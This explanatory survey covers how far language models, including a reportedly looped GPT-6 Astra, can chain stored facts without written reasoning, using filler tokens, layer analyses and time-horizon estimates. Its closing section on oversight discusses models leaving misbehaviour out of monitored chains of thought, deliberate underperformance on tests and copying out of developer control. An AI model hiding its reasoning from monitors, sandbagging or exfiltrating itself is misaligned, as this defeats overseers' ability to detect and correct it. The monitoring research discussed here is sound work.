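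Fine-tuning on 1,000 stories made the effect clearer. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. When the researchers updated only the attention weights, the models did no worse on the longer stories, but their answers appeared at much the same depth for every length. The researchers suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers for ten relations, so they had no layers left to process more.

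## Gemini 3 Pro and other large models answering without written reasoning

Researchers can skip layers in Llama 3.1 70B because Meta publishes its weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders have to judge those models by their answers. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked such models multi-hop questions without allowing them a chain of thought. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop ones. The best models of 2024 had scored about 8 percent on SOCRATES, which asks different questions.

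### Questions linked by numbers

One of Greenblatt's examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, which is the bridge entity, and element 86 is radon. A model needs the exact age, because 85 leads to astatine and 87 to francium. It is also unlikely to have memorised the answer, since writers have little reason to connect Tesla with radon.

Every question starts with a numerical fact, such as an age at death, an atomic number or the number of seats in a state legislature. That number then identifies an element, a US state (by the order in which it joined the union) or the winner of an award in a particular year. Longer questions add further steps, such as finding the state flower of the state whose place in that order is the age at which Pushkin died.

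To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also excluded phrases such as "17th US president", which writers use almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, because they barely require a lookup. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single facts right, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures.

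| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models didn't always do better. For example, Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5. How well a model knows the facts also affects its score. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52 percent, although Gemini fell slightly, to 53 percent.

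The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Google provides no way to switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's reply, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini could still have reasoned without the service he used returning the text. He thought it a little under 10 percent likely that something like this had greatly inflated the scores. That seems reasonable, since a model that wrote out its steps in hidden text should have done much better on four-hop questions. The unusual set-up may also have lowered Gemini's scores.

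### Sums and tables

If models struggle because they must finish each hop before starting the next, they should do better with facts they can retrieve at the same time. Greenblatt tested this with sums, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model can do both in the same layers and add the results later. He then added a lookup that depends on the result, by asking for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

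| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Element whose atomic number is the sum | 36.0% | 7.3% |

The harder questions don't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets of questions don't match exactly. But these models recall facts about the elements very well, so most of the drop must come from having to use a number they have just computed. As in the earlier experiments, the late layers may lack the second fact, or the computed sum may not work as an input to another lookup.

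Models also did better at adding several facts than at following a chain with as many hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. With six facts to add, Gemini came within 10 of the right total 75 percent of the time (the median total was 288), but an approximate result is no use as an intermediate step in a chain.

Putting the facts in the prompt made chains much easier. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, listing every possible entry, such as Nobel Prize winners by year. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. So the model can often complete four hops when it doesn't have to recall the facts. With tables, attention can match entries directly, and the model could even use the doubling method, which is hard to apply to stored facts.

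### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Gemini's scores of 60 percent on two hops and 34 percent on three also depended on meaningless filler tokens. Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, before the model had to answer. Without them, Gemini scored 46 and 18 percent, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent.

This ability was fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably from filler or repeated questions. On 907 competition mathematics problems, filler that counted to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. The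 gain was the same when he told the model that the numbers were distractors, so the filler probably doesn't work as a hint to try harder. But on generated arithmetic problems, filler hardly changed GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53 to 32 percent.

Each filler token has its own position, where the model runs all its attention and MLP sublayers. Three hundred extra tokens therefore give the model three hundred more places to look up facts and hold results, but they don't add layers. At layer 20, the answer position can read only what a filler position has computed by the end of layer 19. A written reasoning step, by contrast, carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

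Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. They count the longest series of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of $T$ tokens, the count is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

Lengthening a prompt from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens raises this from about 11,521 to 11,529, or less than 0.1 percent, and only because attention has more numbers to add up. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows more generally that transformers with a fixed number of layers and any polynomial amount of filler can compute exactly what constant-depth threshold circuits can. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved the same limit for transformers without filler.

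Why extra positions help with a chain of facts is less obvious than why they help with a sum of several facts. The model might use them to retrieve Tesla's age more reliably, or to look up elements 85, 86 and 87 before determining which one is right. Either would make a chain more likely to succeed without adding a layer, but nobody outside Google can check which, if either, happens in Gemini.

Repeating the question often works about as well as filler. In the Tesla question, "element" comes before "Tesla", so the model can't use "Tesla" when it processes "element". Every word in a second copy can attend to the whole first copy, although the repetition, like filler, adds no layers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from early 2025 or before. A second copy significantly improved the score in 47 of 70 tests and significantly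 lowered it in none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help these models, so the gain came from the repeated words, not just the extra positions.

### What open models compute at filler positions

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the internals of two large open models that benefit from filler, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54 to 72 percent on problems such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, and from 31 to 61 percent on short systems of equations in which each value depends on an earlier one. So filler can help a lot even when the steps have to happen in order.

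With filler present, the answer position in DeepSeek attended much less to the question and more to the filler, which had itself attended to the question. When the model had to add two stored facts, the logit lens showed the first number at early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

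With filler, the intermediate values in the equations appeared in the same order across the layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. The theory predicts this if filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more layers, although the comparison relies on looking at averages for one task.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the filler positions contain by running pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact. They copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions and became the output in 13 percent of cases. In a similar test with two stored facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 percent of the effect on the ranking. Replacing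 the other 41 positions had little effect.

This is causal evidence that intermediate results at these positions help determine the answer. The low rate of complete exchanges suggests that the model also gets information in other ways. The evidence may not apply to every large model, since a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained a little from filler on questions about letters in names but nothing on sums.

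### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Think Fast* describes a much broader test than chains of award winners and atomic numbers. Ward, Gould and Woodruff presented its results in June 2026 in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The test covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The main results use only tasks with short answers, so that models can't write out their reasoning in a long reply.

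To compare such different tasks, the researchers used the time a person needs for each one, with pen, paper and a calculator. They had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for estimates. For each model they then fitted a curve to its success rate on tasks that take a person $t$ minutes:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log_2 t + b)}}, \qquad t_{50} = 2^{-b/a}$$

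The 50 percent time horizon, $t_{50}$, is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. With the invented values $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, it is $2^{1.6}$, or about 3 minutes. The same model would succeed on 73 percent of 45-second tasks and 27 percent of 12-minute ones. Because the curve is shallow, a modest change in the success rates can change the horizon substantially.

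Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 62 minutes). Such horizons have doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days). Horizons on software tasks with a chain of thought have doubled about twice as fast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* suggests the later GPT-6 Astra reaches 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought.

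As a check, Ward and colleagues replaced human time with the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed for a correct answer. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. The two measures agree well enough to make steady growth fairly certain, but the 3-minute figure is much less certain.

Some of the questions test recall, so a model that has memorised more facts will get a longer horizon even if it reasons no better. Ward and colleagues accept this, but argue that the horizon still tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly, because many of the questions mainly require reasoning. Their separate estimates for different subjects support this argument, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days.

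Human time is also a poor measure of how many steps a model has to take in sequence. Someone who knows Tesla's age at death and the periodic table can name the element with that atomic number (radon) in seconds, yet Opus 4 fails on most questions of this kind. Conversely, Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that take a person an hour than on five-minute ones. However, all the short-answer tasks longer than half an hour come from one benchmark, so that result may reflect what the benchmark tests more than how long its tasks take. A three-minute horizon therefore can't be converted into a number of hops.

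### From scores to layers

Greenblatt's scores show that some large models can combine stored facts without writing out intermediate steps, unless shortcuts are far more common in his questions than they appear. Any steps that depend on one another must then fit into one pass through the layers, because filler tokens can't carry a later layer's result back to the first layer.

The scores might also reflect a limit on depth. Gemini's accuracy fell from 60 percent at two hops to 34 percent at three, a factor of 0.57. If it had fallen by the same factor again at four hops, the model would have scored about 19 percent, well above chance. Running out of layers would probably cause a steeper drop. But this is weak evidence, because the four-hop questions combine different kinds of facts, which may be harder to recall.

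Greater depth probably doesn't explain most of the progress since GPT-4. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By comparison, at one doubling a year, the time horizon would have grown about eightfold in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. The newer models may store facts in more of their layers or use their layers more efficiently, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

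They also can't show whether Gemini represents the number 86 as an intermediate step between Tesla and radon, which is element 86. Someone with access to the model's weights could test this by replacing its representation of 86 with that of 79 and checking whether the answer changes to "gold", which is element 79.

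## Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times, with the same weights, before it predicts a token. Back-patching and back attention let already trained models use their lower layers again, and looping builds this reuse into the model from the start. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which news reports describe as a looped transformer. Without written reasoning, it can answer questions that require linking more stored facts than its predecessor could. Experiments on small models show that looping can have this effect, but it is much less certain that looping explains Astra's results.

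### Running the same layers again

Let $f$ stand for a whole stack of layers and $H^{(k)}$ for the residual stream at all positions after $k$ passes through it. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, write the basic design like this:

$$H^{(0)} = W[x], \qquad H^{(k+1)} = f\big(H^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{logits} = H^{(K)}\, W^{\top}$$

$W[x]$ contains the token vectors of the prompt, and $K$ is the number of passes. An ordinary transformer has $K = 1$. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers.

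An ordinary transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it as a second hop, but a looped transformer can use a single copy. Asked for the sister of Ada's boss, it retrieves Ben in the first pass. The second pass starts at the bottom layer with Ben already in the residual stream, so the layers that store who his sister is can retrieve her, wherever they are in the stack. Even the toy model with swapped layers would reach the right answer. Its second pass would carry "Texas" to the last position, where the Austin unit would respond to it in the third pass.

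### What looping adds in controlled comparisons

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared a model with $k$ layers, the same model looped $L$ times, and an ordinary model with $kL$ layers. On addition, Sanford and colleagues' $k$-hop task and synthetic maths problems, the looped model nearly matched the deep one and clearly beat the shallow one, so these tasks need depth more than extra parameters. The researchers also proved that a looped model can simulate $T$ steps of a chain of thought in $T$ passes. But the links of the $k$-hop task are all in the prompt, so the results on that task don't show whether looping helps with facts stored in the model's weights.

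*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, looped transformers with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger one has 48 layers and runs them four times. On many benchmarks the two models matched ordinary transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, although those had different training data. In a more informative controlled experiment, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store per parameter, but it made the model better at combining them. We would expect this if looping lets a model reuse a fact it has stored once.

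*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) directly tested chains of stored facts. It kept 5 percent of the facts out of all two-hop training examples, much as Wang and colleagues had done. According to Fu and colleagues, looped models in this and other work, unlike ordinary transformers, can answer some but far from all questions that combine two facts held out this way.

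### Readable after one pass, but hard to use

Fu and colleagues wanted to know why looped models still fail. They invented facts about two separate groups of 500 entities each, A and B, using the same 50 relations for both. The training data contained all 10,000 facts and 10,000 two-hop questions about group A, but no two-hop questions about group B. The looped model ran its layers twice. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation but had separate weights for each half, and so had twice as many layer parameters.

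| | New questions, group A | Questions, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | below 20% | about 0% |
| Looped transformer | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The looped model took two steps to answer two-hop questions. When the researchers read its prediction after one pass, it was right on every one-hop question but on only 8.8 percent of the two-hop questions in its training data. After the second pass, it answered all of those two-hop questions correctly. Early in training, it had answered them after one pass, which means it had memorised them. Its one-pass accuracy on them collapsed as its accuracy on new questions rose.

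The model failed more than nine out of ten questions about group B, even though it could recall every individual fact in one pass. The first hop did not explain these failures either, because after one pass the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 for both groups.

The remaining problem was the form of the intermediate result. In the first pass, the layers read clean token vectors. In the second, they read whatever the first pass produced, and this pointed only roughly in the direction of the bridge entity's token vector. The cosine similarity was 0.33 for group A and 0.27 for group B. To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed the state $h$ at the bridge position between the two passes, without any further training:

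$$h \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(w_b)$$

Here $w_b$ is the token vector of whichever entity the logit lens ranked first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on group B rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, accuracy approached 100 percent for both groups. The change adds no information the model didn't already have, so this is strong causal evidence that the second pass uses the bridge entity and that the form of the entity's representation had limited accuracy.

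Shi's experiments on ordinary models suggest the same kind of bottleneck, but the token vector was a poor target in those models. This is probably because a looped model begins the second hop at the lowest layer, which normally reads token vectors, whereas Llama or Qwen begins it at a middle layer, where entities are represented differently.

DiscoLoop builds the correction into the model. After each pass except the last, it adds an average of all token vectors, weighted by their logit-lens probabilities $p_v$:

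$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v\, w_v\Big)$$

If the state gives Ben a probability of 0.9 and Cleo 0.1, the model adds a vector that is mostly "Ben". On three-hop questions about group B, DiscoLoop's accuracy was well above zero, while the ordinary and looped models failed completely. When the facts were written as English sentences, DiscoLoop scored about 95 percent on two-hop questions about group B.

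The benefit was small in ordinary language modelling. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics, and the average score on seven benchmarks was 49.3 with plain looping and 50.5 with the correction. Every entity in the symbolic experiments was a single token, but most real names take several. No single token vector then stands for the whole entity, which may make the correction harder to apply.

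More passes don't always help. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results and even undo finished solutions. Liu proposes a learned rule for how much of each update to accept. With this rule, a 7-million-parameter model solved 97.9 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. Sudoku requires almost no stored facts, so this doesn't show that a language model could follow a chain of thousands of hops.

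### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The claim that Astra loops comes from the press. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch article, which cites a report by The Information on 1 September that Astra would use "recurrent depth", another name for looping.

OpenAI has not confirmed these reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to them by saying that the depth of its frontier models, explicitly including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A looped model could fit this description, but so could an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4. Pachocki also said that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The rest of the evidence comes from Astra's answers.

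### A question that gains a hop at each step

Rohan Subramani gave 24 prompts to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions to answer immediately. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, for a total of 540 runs per model. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any of the runs. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's international airport is named after. Answering takes three steps: from the city to the inventor, from the surname to its length, and from that number to the element. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with a description the model must resolve first.

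| The question starts from | Steps | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The best models in Greenblatt's tests scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, though he used different questions and averaged his results over many of them.

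The percentages measure how consistently a model answers one question, not what share of such questions it can answer. The fall from 70 to 62 percent could easily be chance, but the fall from 62 to 20 percent is too large to be chance. Even so, 20 percent is hardly evidence of a six-step chain. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a model could guess the right element perhaps one time in six from the form of the question alone.

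Astra might also reach the right inventor without working out the river or the capital, because few international airports are named after inventors. But if it always took this shortcut, adding steps at the beginning should make no difference, and its accuracy fell as he added them. Astra therefore seems to depend on the earlier steps in at least some runs.

Another question avoids this shortcut. It asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol never did. Subramani then described sake only as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra still answered correctly every time, and Sol did so in 5 percent of runs. Since he made up many of the questions himself, Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. Both models failed every time at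 decoding a cipher from one example.

### How long is Astra's time horizon?

A much broader comparison used 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, the test on which GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes without a chain of thought. On a task that involves following a chain of links given in the prompt, Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. With the doubling method, six layers are in principle enough for ten such hops, so following these chains doesn't require an unusually deep model. Astra also correctly answered 77 percent of the competition maths problems, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5, and 89 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 64 percent.

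Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks that take a person more than an hour or two, so the usual calculation could not give a reliable time horizon. The fitted curve was almost flat. It gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tasks, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper end.

To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. They think 15 to 40 minutes is most likely.

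A reader discussing these results objected that this assumption determines the answer. The data don't show that Astra would score zero on every longer task, and the reader would not have been surprised by a 60 percent success rate on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. In this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and one can say only that it is probably above 8 minutes.

One of the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short tasks. It solved 31 percent of the Sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles, which combine Sudoku with arithmetic, so it would probably fail at longer versions. The central estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours in all the variations of the invented benchmarks that the researchers tried. The upper limit varied far more, rising to 219 hours with only one invented benchmark.

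The reader seems right about the upper limit. The zeros are a guess about tasks nobody gave the model, and they account for nearly all the evidence above two hours. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. Even that is three times GPT-5.5's horizon, although the interval for GPT-5.5 was very wide. It is much more certain that Astra improved than by how much.

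The horizon also varies widely between tasks, which a single overall figure doesn't show. Among the benchmarks with a usable separate estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging, from an agent's actions alone, whether the agent was sabotaging its task. Subramani's hardest questions would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes, yet Astra often failed them.

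### Similar depth, more hops

Opaque serial depth is the name that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give to their count of the longest series of operations between one readable token and the next. Every written token restarts the count, but a second pass through the layers does not. If $L$ is the number of layers, $K$ the number of passes and $c$ the number of operations in a row within one layer, then

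$$\text{opaque serial depth} \approx c\,K L$$

Looping Gemma 3 27B twice would roughly double its limit of about 11,500 operations. Each loop can also pass far more information to the next than a written token can. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, whereas the residual stream has thousands of numbers at every position.

Pachocki's statement limits how much deeper Astra can be than GPT-4, but it doesn't limit the number of hops in the same proportion, because depth measures operations, not useful lookups. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra runs 60 layers three times. (OpenAI hasn't published these figures.) Astra's depth would be 180 layers, less than twice GPT-4's. But if both models stored most of their facts in one band of layers, GPT-4 would pass through that band once for each token and Astra three times. A bridge entity found too late for a lookup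 in the first pass could still be looked up in the second.

An ordinary transformer could also perform more reasoning hops without adding layers if it learned to use its late layers for further lookups as well as for refining a prediction.

### Looping, better pretraining or a state passed between tokens

Subramani considers looping a likely explanation for Astra's results. This fits well with the experiments on small models, in which looped models beat ordinary ones at following a chain of separately stored facts. He also objects that calling Astra more intelligent explains nothing unless one can say what lets it retrieve and combine more facts in a row. The objection is fair, but looping isn't the only possible explanation, because better training could also lead a model to use its layers more fully.

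OpenAI has evidence that better pretraining matters. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the model after pretraining, has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The paper also reports that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Its summary therefore supports both explanations, but does not include an estimate of how much each contributed to Astra.

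Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's published record perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A sharp improvement in pretraining shortly before Astra could help explain the sharp improvement in its answers. But time horizons without a chain of thought were already doubling about once a year while perplexity was nearly flat, so perplexity can't be the whole explanation. The record may also be misleading, because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens during the flat period, which could hide some progress.

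draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps. The post argues that architecture can add to the effect, and gives Astra's reported looping as an example. The two causes are hard to separate, because looping can itself improve pretraining. *SMELT* (2026) estimates that looped models need 7 to 18 percent less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same loss. If Astra does loop, some of its lower perplexity may come from looping.

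A third possibility is that Astra passes a hidden state from one token to the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which the final state at each token feeds into the computation for the next, in both the prompt and the answer. If the recurrent part has $L_D$ layers, the longest path through the model after $t$ tokens is $t\,L_D$ layers. With 40 recurrent layers and a 50-token question, the path is 2,000 layers long before the model writes anything. Such a model might follow very long chains of steps, although Zhang says any gain in reasoning remains to be shown.

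This is the least likely of the three explanations for Astra. A depth that grew with every token would soon exceed twice GPT-4's, so Pachocki's statement could be true only if he counted the depth for each token separately. No report claims that Astra works this way. A model with so much hidden depth should also have less trouble with a fifth or sixth hop than Astra does.

Looping and better pretraining probably both contributed, if the reports about looping are right. Astra improved on science questions as well as on chains of facts, which looks like the result of better training in general. The change from 0 to 70 percent on the Danube question looks more like the removal of a specific obstacle, but it is only one question. If Astra loops, OpenAI could test this directly by reading the residual stream after each pass, as Fu and colleagues did, and checking whether a longer chain needs a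 later pass. Its researchers could also replace Belgrade with another capital between two passes and see whether the answer changes to match.

### Consequences for oversight

Developers often use a second model to read an AI agent's chain of thought and look for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because it lets people follow much of a model's reasoning in ordinary language. The method works only if the model has to write down the steps that matter. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, and that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far less well. A model that can take four or five steps silently, whether through looping or better pretraining, can leave those steps out of its chain of thought. Astra's system card, as quoted in *astra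 is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. How dangerous this is depends on how many steps a harmful plan takes. Subramani guesses that deliberately underperforming on a test would take a model no more than three hops, whereas copying itself out of a developer's control would take many more. If so, Astra could carry out the simplest kinds of deception without any written reasoning, but it would still have to write out long plans.
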